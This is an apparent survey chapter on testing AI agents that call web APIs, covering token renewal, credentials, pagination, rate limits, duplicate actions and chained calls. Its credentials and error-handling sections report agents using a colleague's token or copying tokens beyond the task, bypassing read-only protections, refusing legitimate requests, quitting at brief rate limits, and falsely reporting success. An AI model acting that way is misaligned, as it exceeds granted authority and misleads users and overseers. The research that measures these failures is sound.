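Suppose an access token is valid for 3,600 seconds and a job takes 5,400. Even if the agent obtains the token just as the job starts, the token expires two thirds of the way through, so the agent must renew it at least once. In general, if a job makes requests for T seconds and each token lasts L seconds, the minimum number of renewals is

⌈T/L⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here, 5,400/3,600 is 1.5, which rounds up to 2 and gives one renewal.

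An OAuth server normally states a token's lifetime when it issues the token, so the agent can renew it before it expires. Waiting for a 401 and renewing then also works. Some servers replace the refresh token at each renewal, and the agent has to store the new one. An agent that keeps the old refresh token would complete the 5,400-second job but fail in a 9,000-second job, which needs two renewals.

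A one-hour token doesn't expire during a ten-minute benchmark run, so to test renewal, testers have to issue shorter-lived tokens, simulate the clock, as *ContractBench* (2026) does, or give the agent a token that has already expired. Wan and colleagues chose the last option for the task "stn-12", their running example for APIFlow-Bench.

The task is a support ticket. A program that fetches a reading every night has failed with a 401 because its token has expired. The ticket includes the failed request, and the error message contains the address for renewing the token. The agent has to return the current reading and its reference identifier.

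To succeed, the agent must renew the token and use it on the current version of the endpoint, the only one that returns the correct reading. A deprecated version returns different numbers, and a summary endpoint returns a rounded reading. An agent that uses either will report a plausible but wrong number. The grader checks that the correct reading, a canary value, came from the right response, and separately checks the final answer.

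Because the error message gives the renewal address, stn-12 does not test whether an agent can find out how a service handles authentication. A harder version could return a bare 401 and describe renewal only in the documentation. That would still satisfy Wan and colleagues' rule that the agent must be able to learn every requirement from the documentation or a truthful error message. They adopted the rule because a hidden requirement rewards reckless guessing, and a careful agent that reported it was blocked would be marked wrong.

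The 19 models passed 80.7% of the 6,078 trials labelled as authentication. Of the seven abilities, only discovery had a lower pass rate. Excluding the groups of tasks that no model ever passed raises the authentication rate to 86.1%. Neither figure measures authentication alone, because each chain of linked subtasks is labelled only with its dominant ability, and a run can fail at any point in the chain.

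Of the three longest authentication chains, each with 20 subtasks, only one had any passes, and its pass rate was 17.9%. In 77 of that chain's 78 failed runs, the data in the simulated services passed every check and only the final answer was wrong, so trouble logging in or keeping credentials working is very unlikely to have caused those failures.

### How other benchmarks handle login

Like Shepard and Salimans, *MultiVerse* (2026) and *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) simulate business software without a real login. *MultiVerse* gives agents replicas of HubSpot, Jira and LinkedIn that don't include OAuth. *Agent-Diff* replicates the APIs of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agent's code contains a placeholder instead of a credential, and a proxy between the agent and the replicas handles authentication.

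Researchers who use real services often avoid the ones that are hard to log in to. *SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,141 MCP servers to study how agents discover tools. It excluded servers that needed a private workspace or user-specific credentials, as well as deprecated servers, servers that only a hosting platform can run, and servers that depend on input other than text. Together, these exclusions removed 31.7% of the collection and left 779 servers. The researchers manually set up essential servers that needed only an ordinary API token.

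These exclusions make an experiment easier to repeat, but they also change what it covers. A server that needs a private workspace may hold the invoices, messages or customer records that a company wants its agent to work with. The remaining servers will tend to offer public data and services with simple access.

AppWorld requires agents to log in to applications on behalf of a simulated person, the "supervisor". In the prompt reproduced in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (2026), the agent can fetch all of this person's passwords from a supervisor app with a single call that takes no parameters. It then sends the username and password to an application's login endpoint and receives an access token. The API descriptions in *Neural Agent Compiler* (2026) show that later calls take this token as a parameter.

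The agent doesn't have to work out this procedure itself, however, because both prompts contain a worked example. The prompt in *PORA* (2026) also supplies the line of code for logging in. It tells the agent never to retype a password or "repair" its punctuation, so some agents had probably been spoiling valid passwords. With prompts like these, an AppWorld run tests whether an agent can carry out a login that has already been explained to it.

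### Credentials that belong to someone else

An agent can be skilled at authentication and still use a credential it had no right to use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may perform the requested action. A service can check a valid token's scope, but not whether the token's owner agreed to this particular use.

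*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tests what agents do when they can access somebody else's credential. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had a language model continue it by writing the user's messages and the computer's replies. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to upload its changes to a shared project and propose them for review. The service rejects the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague.

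The three models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often, but the 95% confidence intervals for 1 and 6 runs in 100 overlap, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, switched anyway and submitted the changes under the colleague's name. When the user objected and asked whether the agent could withdraw the submission, the agent used the colleague's account again to withdraw it.

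Lim and Neo also cite a case that OpenAI reported. A user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job alive, and the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

The rates of 1% to 6% probably understate how often agents misuse a credential once they have found it, because in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. If agents found the credential in only 50 of 100 runs and used it in six, the rate among those 50 runs would be 12%. A tester should therefore record separately whether the agent found the credential and whether it used it.

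It also matters whether the agent knows the rule. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. Agents tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs, perhaps because they took the protection for a fault. After the researchers added a written rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 runs. A test of borrowed credentials could likewise include runs without a written rule, to show what the agent assumes, and runs with one, to show whether it obeys.

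### Scoring ability and entitlement separately

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a simple way to score whether an agent stayed within its authority. The authority, B, covers the data and tools the agent may use, the scope of its task and how long its permission lasts. The grader gives each action aᵢ a mark φ(aᵢ, B), which is 1 if the action falls outside that authority and 0 otherwise. A run breaks the rules if

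Σ φ(aᵢ, B) > 0

that is, if at least one action was out of bounds. The time limit is relevant to credentials because a token that a colleague lends for one job is not the agent's to use next week.

A grader can combine this mark with an ordinary check of whether the agent finished the job. In the invoice job, four different runs might look like this:

| What the agent does | Job finished | Stayed within its authority |
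|---|---|---|
| Renews its own token and posts the totals | Yes | Yes |
| Finds a colleague's token and posts the totals with it | Yes | No |
| Learns that its access has been revoked, and reports this | No | Yes |
| Gives up although it could have renewed its own token | No | Yes |

An agent that uses a colleague's token has shown that it can authenticate, but it should still fail the test. A single pass-or-fail score can't record both the skill and the violation.

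Two agents that don't finish a task get the same marks, even if only one behaved correctly. To tell them apart, the tester has to know whether there was a permitted way to finish. A good approach is to build each task in two versions, one with a permitted route and one without, and require the right behavior in both.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether agents follow a company's rules about who may request what. Each request comes in two versions, one permitted and one prohibited, and the agent's tools work in both. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, which the company allows only after verifying the recipient. The agent has to look up whether this has happened. It passes the pair only if it completes the payment in the permitted version and neither pays nor opens the recipient's confidential record in the prohibited one.

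The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. The two GPT-6.2 configurations refused 31.8% and 45.2% of the legitimate requests, while the two Gemini 4 configurations took no harmful actions but opened protected records too early in about a third of the prohibited cases. Across all models, 78.3% of the violations involved reading records too early. Reading a record doesn't change it, so a grader that checked only the final data would have missed most of the violations.

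Zhao and Lin used trial runs to choose tasks that models found difficult, so the 59.8% figure isn't an estimate of how agents would do in an ordinary office. In a separate experiment, they told four models which checks to make but not how the checks would turn out. On 12 tasks with protected records, the models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of pairs without this help and between 97.2% and 100% with it. The models could apply the rules well enough once they knew what to check, but without the help they often failed to look for the rule before acting.

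### How often secrets leak

An agent that holds a password or token can give it away by mistake. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models for this, using invented services and passwords. In the simplest setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in. Half the links lead to an unsafe page, such as one with a misspelled domain name or a certificate warning. The researchers recorded what each page received rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done.

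Claude Sonnet 5 leaked information in 19.9% of the unsafe cases, the lowest rate, and Llama-3.1-8B in 76.7%, the highest. These rates depend on a strict definition of a leak, which includes submitting information to a page with the correct domain name but an unencrypted connection. Sending a password this way is a real risk, but it is different from giving the password to a fraudster. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted information to 90.6% of the unencrypted pages, compared with 9.4% of the pages with misspelled domain names. Unencrypted pages account for roughly 29 of its 80 leaks.

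Ahmed and colleagues also counted how often agents failed to submit anything to a legitimate page, since an agent that never logs in can't leak a password. In a second setting, the agent sorted an inbox and nobody asked it to log in. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its failure rate on legitimate requests rose from 6.6% to 88.3%, so most of its apparent improvement in security came from submitting less overall.

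The hardest setting combined a phishing email with a genuine task, such as paying a bill that was due. To succeed, the agent had to ignore the link in the email, find the trusted address in its account records or an older message, and log in there. GPT-5-mini had the highest success rate, at 27.7%. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in these cases but never completed the login.

When the researchers gave agents the official domain names and told them to compare these with the link, GPT-5-mini's leak rate in the simplest setting fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. The model also completed more of the legitimate logins.

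Agents can also leak secrets when nobody is trying to trick them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, covering 12 ordinary office tasks. In one, the agent writes welcome emails to new employees from handover files that also contain passwords and an API key. In another, it moves settings from a private code repository to a public one and has to leave out the access tokens.

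The institutes scored correctness and safety separately. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the test environment. These numbers cover all kinds of sensitive information, not just credentials. In one set of 60 runs, an agent met every safety criterion but completed only 35 jobs correctly. If an agent never sent an email, the graders marked the criteria about the email's contents as "not applicable" rather than as passed.

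Sometimes the leak comes from the software around the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent, and found credential leaks in 520 of them (3.1%), including 83 that were deliberately malicious. Debug messages caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. The code prints a key or token as it runs, and the harness passes the output to the model, which can then reveal the secret in response to a later question. Other skills had a key written into the code. A tester who finds a secret in an agent's messages should therefore trace where it first appeared before attributing the leak to the model.

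### Keeping secrets away from the model

Many of these leaks, such as pasting a credential into an email or a fake login page, would be impossible if the agent never received the credential. A credential vault stores it in a separate system, and the agent only specifies which connection to use. A trusted program outside the agent's reach then adds the credential to the request, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that connection.

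Kenney and colleagues tested a vault of this kind made by their own company, Corvic AI. In one experiment, the agent's code sent a request to GitHub without a credential, and GitHub accepted it because the vault had added one on the way. The code then contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none had received the credential. The researchers also looked for it in the program's settings and in 12 files where credentials are often stored, and didn't find it. All 16 checks passed. This is a small test by people with an interest in the product, and it did not cover OAuth renewal.

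A vault doesn't limit what an agent may do with a connection. If the stored token permits deleting every invoice, an agent can delete them all without seeing the token. Kenney and colleagues rated several risks on a scale that goes up to 25. They judged that the vault reduces the risk posed by secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk posed by overly broad permissions only from 20 to 15.

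The proxy in *Agent-Diff* does much the same job as a vault, which is a reasonable defence of benchmarks that leave out login. A company whose harness attaches every credential gains little from knowing whether a model can perform an OAuth exchange. A benchmark without login may even resemble that company's work more closely than one in which the model handles passwords.

Even when the harness handles authentication, the agent still has to choose the right connection. A vault might hold both a read-only connection and an administrator's connection to the billing service, and the invoice job needs only the read-only one. If the tester offers both, an agent that picks the administrator's connection may post the correct totals, but it has used more authority than the job required.

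The agent also has to handle failures it can't repair. The economic data service rejected Kenney and colleagues' request because somebody had misconfigured the connection, and retrying would not have fixed it. A tester can reproduce this kind of failure by revoking a stored credential before the run starts. A good agent would tell the user which connection failed and pass on the error message. An agent that asked the user to paste a new key into the chat might finish the job, but it would expose the secret in the chat, which the vault was meant to prevent.

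## Long result lists, rate limits and errors

An agent with a working credential can still read only part of a result list, send requests too fast or repeat an action that has already taken effect. Suppose the billing service in the invoice job now holds 1,043 unpaid invoices and returns at most 100 per request. The list fills 11 pages, so an agent that stops after the first has seen 9.6% of the invoices.

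### How services divide a list

With offset pagination, the agent specifies how many records to skip. It requests offset 0, then 100, then 200, up to 1,000. Offsets are easy to get wrong. If an agent asks for 500 invoices at a time, the service may return only 100 without warning. An agent that still raises its offset by 500 each time reads only invoices 1–100, 501–600 and 1,001–1,043, or 243 of the 1,043.

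Offsets can also make an agent repeat or miss items when the list changes between requests. Suppose a service lists unpaid invoices newest first, 100 to a page. If someone issues a new invoice after the agent has read page one, the 100th invoice becomes the 101st. The agent then asks to skip 100 invoices and receives that one again. If a customer instead pays an invoice on page one, it drops off the list and the 101st invoice becomes the 100th, so the agent skips that invoice without having read it.

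A tester can't detect either error by counting rows, and has to compare invoice identifiers instead. After the new invoice, the service holds 1,044 unpaid invoices and the agent has 1,044 rows, but one of them is a repeat. After the payment, both counts are 1,042, but the agent's rows include a paid invoice and lack an unpaid one.

With cursor pagination, each response contains a marker that the agent sends back unchanged to get the next page. If the marker records the last invoice delivered, the service can continue from that invoice's place in the order, and neither change causes a duplicate or a gap. *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026), which is one person's draft and not a standard, recommends cursors because the agent then has no arithmetic to do. Its sample cursor, "eyJvIjoyMH0", decodes to {"o":20}, apparently an offset of 20. A cursor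 like that would repeat and skip records just as a plain offset does, so testers can't assume that every cursor prevents these errors.

Some services send the full address of the next page, and the agent follows these links until a response has none. The address may contain an offset or a cursor, so following links has the same weaknesses as whichever method the address uses. Services often put the link in a header, so the agent won't see it if its tool returns only the body of the response.

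A tester can test persistence alone by keeping the list fixed and counting the distinct invoices the agent retrieves. If the task requires only the exact total, the service should not also provide that total on a summary endpoint. To test how an agent handles changes, the tester can add or remove an invoice between two known requests, but must decide beforehand which totals to accept.

### Whether agents ask for the next page

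*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes an agent that searched a calendar with a tool that returns at most five events, a limit stated in the tool's description. When the tool returned five events, the agent treated them as the complete set and based its answer on them.

Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied logs from software that connects coding agents to seven business services. Some responses were too long to deliver whole. For example, 37% of calls to one project-tracking tool exceeded a budget of 8,000 tokens. No agent asked for the second part of an over-long response. The researchers saw this in a single deployment and could not confirm it elsewhere. A coding agent may also have no need to read on when it is looking for one file, whereas adding up debts requires the full list.

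A controlled experiment in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the newest models fetch the remaining results when a response indicates there are more. In one of its 16 kinds of task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The search returns one reservation, along with a count of two matches and a "has_more" field set to true. Of 36 earlier models, 23 canceled or otherwise acted on the visible reservation in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second record and never acted on a guess.

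These three models were much less careful when the sign was missing or elsewhere. When the search returned only the first match, with no hint of another, they acted on it in 93% to 100% of runs. A note in the response reduced this to between 3% and 14%. When only the tool's description mentioned the limit, they acted in 38% to 81% of runs. An agent may therefore read every page of results from one service but stop early on another that explains its page limit only in the documentation.

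The software between an agent and a service sometimes removes the sign that more results exist. Zhao and colleagues had a language model classify 418 lookup tools by their source code. About two in five of the MCP and toolkit tools that cap their results gave no indication that more records existed. One of them wraps an endpoint of the payment company Stripe and drops the "has_more" field that Stripe sends. An agent using this tool isn't told that more records exist, so a tester should check what the model received before blaming the agent for stopping early.

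The researchers found a similar problem in τ-bench, where one tool returns only the first customer with a given name and zip code. They added a customer with the same name and zip code as an existing one, and listed the new customer first so the tool would return that account. Thirteen earlier agents then changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The original benchmark could not reveal this problem because no two of its customers shared both details.

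### Waiting out a rate limit

Many services enforce their rate limits with a token bucket. Here a token is just a counter and has nothing to do with access tokens. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens per minute. Each request uses one, and a request that finds the bucket empty gets a 429. In t minutes, a client can make at most B + rt successful requests, so N requests take at least

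(N − B) / r minutes.

Suppose the billing service's bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 100 a minute. An agent that reads the 11 pages and then requests each invoice's details in a separate call makes 1,054 calls. The full bucket covers the first 20, and the other 1,034 take at least 1,034/100, or about 10.3, minutes. If the service also has a bulk endpoint that returns the details of 100 invoices at once, an agent that finds and uses it needs only 22 calls, and the limit delays it by little more than a second.

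A 429 response often includes a Retry-After header, which gives either a number of seconds or a date. Gaikwad's sample response says to wait 30 seconds and adds a field that marks the error as worth retrying. If there is no such header, the usual method is exponential backoff with a random delay. Before retry n, counting from zero, the client waits for a random time between 0 and

min(M, b × 2ⁿ) seconds,

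where b is the starting delay and M the longest delay allowed. If b is 1, the upper limits are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on up to M. The randomness prevents a crowd of clients that the service rejected together from all returning together. A single agent can create such a crowd by sending many requests in parallel.

An agent that ignores Retry-After and keeps sending requests may still get every page once the limit lifts and answer correctly, so the tester needs the time of each request to see whether it waited. Wan and colleagues record whether an agent backed off after a 429 but do not require it for a pass. That is reasonable when the score measures completed work, but a real service might suspend the account for ignoring the limit. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists suspension as a "hard" rate limit that no retry can overcome, separate from ordinary 429s. A good agent stops when its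 account is suspended and reports the suspension.

Agents can also give up too soon. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents read files, create an issue and write a report in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. The test software injected faults such as a 429 error that lasted one or five seconds. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it received either a neutral message offering another turn or a guided message. The guided message listed the unfinished steps, then told the agent to report the job as incomplete if any required step remained blocked.

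The guidance lowered GPT-4o mini's rate of fully successful runs to 57.4%, from 65.7% with the neutral message. In 20 matched cases, all involving rate limits, the model succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the guided one. Each time, the guided agent stopped calling tools and reported that the rate limit had blocked it, although the limit lasted at most five seconds. The instruction to report a blockage may have caused this, but Gupta could not isolate the cause because the message also contained other advice.

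GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4o mini (2024), had a similar weakness in a separate experiment. It lost 17 successes when given guidance and gained none, and all the losses came during bursts of server errors. In later experiments with a revised recovery policy, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, with or without advice. A tester who rewards honest reports of failure should therefore include faults that clear on their own, or an agent that quits at the first error will score too well.

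### Retrying without acting twice

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Reading a page and marking an invoice as paid are idempotent, but charging a card is not, because repeating it takes a second payment. A service can make a charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique string that the client attaches to the request. If the client sends the same key again, the service returns the original result without charging the card again.

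When a request times out, the action may or may not have taken effect, so a retry could repeat it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on six simulated services, with actions such as sending messages, charging cards and opening tickets. Li told the agents to do everything exactly once and recorded every action that took effect in a ledger. The six strongest models often checked whether an action had taken effect before retrying, but this helped with only some faults.

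| What really happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect and the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect | Server error (500) | 8% |
| The request was still in progress and took effect later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

Carelessness alone does not explain the 56%, because Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem if the delay has no known limit. Suppose a payment request times out. It might be lost forever, or it might take effect an hour later. For the first hour, every check shows no payment in both cases. An agent that always completes the job within that hour must resend the request when the original is lost, so it will also resend it when the original is merely late, and the customer will pay twice.

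Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%. Idempotency keys worked better. When every service accepted them, agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

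A tester can't rely on the agent's account of these events, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. A test that produces only explicit errors will also miss the problem, because 429s, outages and similar faults led to duplicates in just 0.4% of runs. In the invoice job, the tester could let the chat service post the totals, withhold its reply and then count the messages in the channel.

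Many programming libraries resend failed requests automatically. When Li added this behavior, the share of runs that executed each action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agent never saw the first failure, so it couldn't check whether the action had already gone through. A tester who wants to assess the agent should either turn these retries off or report the agent and the library as one system.

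Preventing duplicate actions also doesn't show an agent whether its action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model responses through several versions of an agent's supporting software and made it crash at chosen moments. The full version caused no repeated actions in 200 crash and replay cases, compared with 117 in each simpler version. When Xu disabled only the step that checks the action's outcome with the service, there were still no duplicates, but the software could not tell whether the action had taken effect in any of the 100 cases where the crash came after it. A good test therefore checks whether the agent can determine if its action took effect, as well as how many times it acted.

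### Noisy replies and misleading errors

Responses can also contain advertisements, vague errors and other material that makes them hard to use. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers from Amazon and three universities, presents *WildAGTEval*, a benchmark that covers eight such complications. It has 86 working functions for tasks such as controlling lights, finding recipes and tracking orders. The researchers used a language model to judge which complications were realistic for each function, and built 60 scenarios that combine into about 32,000 possible test setups.

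They wrote 300 conversations and ran ten models on 50 of them. For four of the complications, they measured how often a model made the right calls with and without the complication. Two others were present in every setup, so there is no such comparison for them. For the two kinds of error, a language model scored the agent's response from 1 to 5.

| Complication | Example | Average result |
|---|---|---|
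| Special format rules | An order number must be "UPS-16", not "16" | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| Functions that look alike | One searches products, another the warehouse | 48.0% → 43.4% |
| Required order of calls | A light must be on before its color can change | In every setup |
| Missing details | A temperature setting has no stated unit | In every setup |
| Unneeded notices | A successful reply also promotes other functions | 75.3% → 73.4% |
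| Irrelevant information | Sponsored recipes appear among the search results | 59.8% → 47.0% |
| Limited feature | Only recent messages are available | 2.77 out of 5 |
| System failure | The database returns a cryptic error code | 3.72 out of 5 |

Irrelevant information hurt performance the most. In one conversation, the user asked for recipes that take under 20 minutes, and the agent correctly left out the sponsored ones. When the user then asked for the fifth and seventh recipes on the list, the agent fetched two sponsored recipes instead.

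The researchers report that irrelevant information lowered scores by an average of 27.3%. The score fell from 59.8 to 47.0, a drop of 12.8 percentage points, or 21% of the original score. They apparently divided the drop by the lower score instead of the original. They also report that scores fell by an average of 34.3% when complications accumulated over a conversation, with the largest fall, 63.2%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they calculated these figures the same way, the drops are about 26% and 39% of the original scores.

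Some agents responded to errors by changing the task. A user asked one agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The service replied that it could retrieve only recent messages, so the agent should have asked for fewer. Instead, it opened the contact list, sent a greeting to the first person on it, and told the user that the message had arrived. Another agent could not list a user's devices because of a database failure, so it guessed device numbers and tried to play a song on each. The song could have played on somebody else's television.

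The researchers say agents did this occasionally but give no rate. All ten models also date from August 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The John Hill case is still a useful template for a test, because a grader that only checked whether the agent had sent a text would have passed the agent. The tester has to check the recipient and compare the agent's final report with what happened.

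More recent studies also find that agents tend to continue with bad data instead of stopping. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faults such as timeouts and out-of-date values. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77, and in most failures the agent confidently used wrong data. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) found that average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were injected. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. However, many of the faults were permanent, so even a perfect agent would have lost points. The study also tested only two models, both from one family, so it is weak evidence about whether larger models handle faults better in general.

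### Live and simulated services

Live services produce faults that test designers didn't think of. But a tester can't make a live service return a rate-limit error (429) on the third page of results, and an outage may affect only some models' tests. Data also change, and mistakes have real consequences. Testers respond by avoiding unreliable services, as Qin and colleagues did when they filtered their collection of endpoints, but this removes many of the faults that made live testing attractive.

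Simulated services can present every model with the same fault at the same moment. Li's services, for example, gave each model identical data and delays. A tester needs this control to compare a lost request with a lost reply, which look the same to the agent. But a simulation includes only the faults its designers imagined. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on their simulated services shows that an agent can handle the failures they modeled, not that it can run any real system.

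Some tests combine real software with artificial faults or altered responses. Gupta ran real GitLab software on a private installation and introduced faults on a schedule, so the application otherwise behaved normally. The timing and frequency of the faults were invented, and GitLab itself might not produce the same errors. Mazumder and Lia record an agent's exchanges with real tools, then run the agent again with one response altered. Their system replays the recorded response when the agent repeats a call and contacts the real tool when the agent makes a new one. This keeps much of the realism, but the real tool's responses can vary between runs.

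Simulation is better for comparing models, because a difference of a few points means little if the models faced different outages. A company that has chosen a model could then run it on a test account with the real service to find faults that the simulation lacks.

### Limits outside the task

The model usually runs behind an API with its own rate limit. If a tester starts hundreds of runs at once, the model's provider may return 429s to the harness. These errors don't come from the billing service, and the agent can't respond to them because the model isn't running. If the harness has no retry logic and the tester counts each interrupted run as a failure, the score partly measures how much capacity the tester had bought.

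Discarding the interrupted runs can distort the score too, because long runs make more model calls and so are more likely to hit a limit. Gupta instead treated their outcomes as unknown and calculated the best and worst cases. For GPT-4.1, 28 of 216 planned comparisons lacked a result. Guidance appeared to raise its success rate by 1.06 percentage points, but the true difference across all planned comparisons could have been from −4.63 to +11.11 points.

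Providers may also block a run for other reasons. Wan and colleagues left one model out of their ranking because a safety filter in its API had blocked 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the runs that the filter allowed. Counting the blocked runs as failures would have given it a score of about 11%. That score might be useful to a company deciding whether to buy access to the model, but it is a poor measure of the model's ability to use APIs.

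Time limits favor fast models. Suppose a job takes 40 model calls and the tester allows 180 seconds, as Gupta did. A model that takes three seconds per call finishes in 120 seconds, while one that takes five needs 200 and fails, even if it takes the same actions. Whether a model passes could also depend on how fast the provider is that day.

A time limit can also rule out an otherwise valid approach. At 100 requests a minute, a ten-minute limit fails every agent that fetches the 1,043 invoices one by one, even if it waits exactly as told. Step limits have a similar effect. With the 50 steps that Shepard and Salimans allow, an agent could read all 11 pages but couldn't make 1,043 further calls unless one step could run a whole program. Such a limit is useful if the tester wants agents to find the bulk endpoint, but the instructions should state the limit.

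Simulated time avoids some of these problems. In Li's environment, an agent waits by calling a tool that moves a virtual clock forward, so even an hour's wait takes almost no real time. The tester doesn't have to keep the run open or penalize a slow model to check whether the agent respected a long Retry-After.

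## Passing results from one call to the next

An agent can find every endpoint in the invoice job, log in, read all four pages and still post a wrong table, because it also has to carry tokens, page markers and customer numbers from one call to the next. If it loses or alters one of these values, or attaches it to the wrong customer, later calls may still return a 200 status.

### Drawing a job as a graph

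Researchers describe composition as a graph. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), each call is a point, and an arrow runs from call A to call B whenever A's output fills one of B's arguments. Following the arrows never leads back to an earlier call, because a call can't use a result that doesn't exist yet.

Suppose the 340 unpaid invoices belong to 60 customers. The graph of the invoice job starts with the token exchange, which has arrows to every billing service request. The four page requests form a chain, since each uses the marker from the page before. Arrows run from the pages to 60 name lookups, one per customer. In the chat service, one call finds the channel's internal identifier and doesn't depend on the billing service. The call that posts the message with the totals uses results from the pages, the name lookups and the channel lookup.

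That makes 67 calls, not counting the documentation search: one for the token, four for the pages, 60 for the names, one for the channel and one for the message. The longest chain of dependent calls is seven, made up of the token, the four pages, one name and the message, so an agent that sends independent calls together could finish in seven rounds.

The parts of this graph can go wrong in different ways. The four pages form a chain, so a bad marker prevents the agent from fetching any later pages. The invoices and the channel lookup are parallel branches, which the agent can work on in any order but must join before it posts. *Firefly* (2026), which describes a method for generating tool-use data, calls the splitting of branches "fan-out" and the joining "fan-in". The 60 name lookups are a loop over a list whose length the agent doesn't know until the pages arrive. If it skips one lookup,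 every other call still works.

The number of calls is a poor measure of composition. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) sorts tasks with several calls into repeated, parallel and nested ones, and only nested calls pass a result from one call to another. An agent that looks up the weather in ten cities makes ten calls, but none of them uses another's result.

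Some calls must follow others without receiving anything from them. For example, a light must be on before its color can change. *ToolVerse* (2026) draws an arrow for these cases too. *ParaAgent* (2026) used language models to judge how 50,011 tools depend on one another and accepted 147,503 dependencies. In 29% of them, one tool needs a value or state that the other produces. The rest are looser ordering relationships that can vary by task.

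An agent that works across several applications must also handle each one's identifiers and formats. In one AutomationBench task, a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event overlap. The agent must read the priority policy in a spreadsheet, check the inbox for an email that may override it, mark whichever has lower priority as rescheduled, and post a summary to Slack with both identifiers. Whether the agent should update Zoom or the calendar depends on what it reads, so nobody can work out the full graph of calls from the prompt alone.

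An agent may make only valid calls and still reschedule the wrong meeting if it reads the spreadsheet but never opens the inbox. According to *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, failures in tasks like this often come from building the wrong dependency graph, even when each tool choice is right.

### Tests in which every call counts

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, tested composition almost in isolation. Their software generates functions with random names such as "func_yep" that each take certain numbers as input and return another number. The agent has to work out from the functions' descriptions which outputs to use as which inputs, then follow these connections to a target value. A function that receives a wrong number returns another wrong number instead of an error, so a mistake can go unnoticed through to the final result.

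GPT-5, the best of the seven models, found the target in 72.5% of runs that required five functions, 38.2% of runs that required ten and 15.0% of runs that required 20. Unneeded functions hurt performance most when their inputs matched the outputs of needed ones. Models often wrote valid calls that contained old or incorrect values. When the harness repeated all known values at each step, GPT-5's success rate in that experiment rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Part of the original failure therefore came from losing track of values, which developers can reduce without changing the model.

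*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from IBM, built more than 8,000 working APIs on top of real databases in 62 subject areas. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 70.4% of the questions that needed a single call and 52.4% of those that needed a chain of calls. The chains were short, averaging two calls and never exceeding five. Every other model lost more than half its accuracy as the chains grew longer. The single-call questions were not individual steps of the chained ones, so some of GPT-5.5's 18-point drop may come from harder questions. Human reviewers also checked 60 chained questions and rated 13% of them below the researchers' quality threshold.

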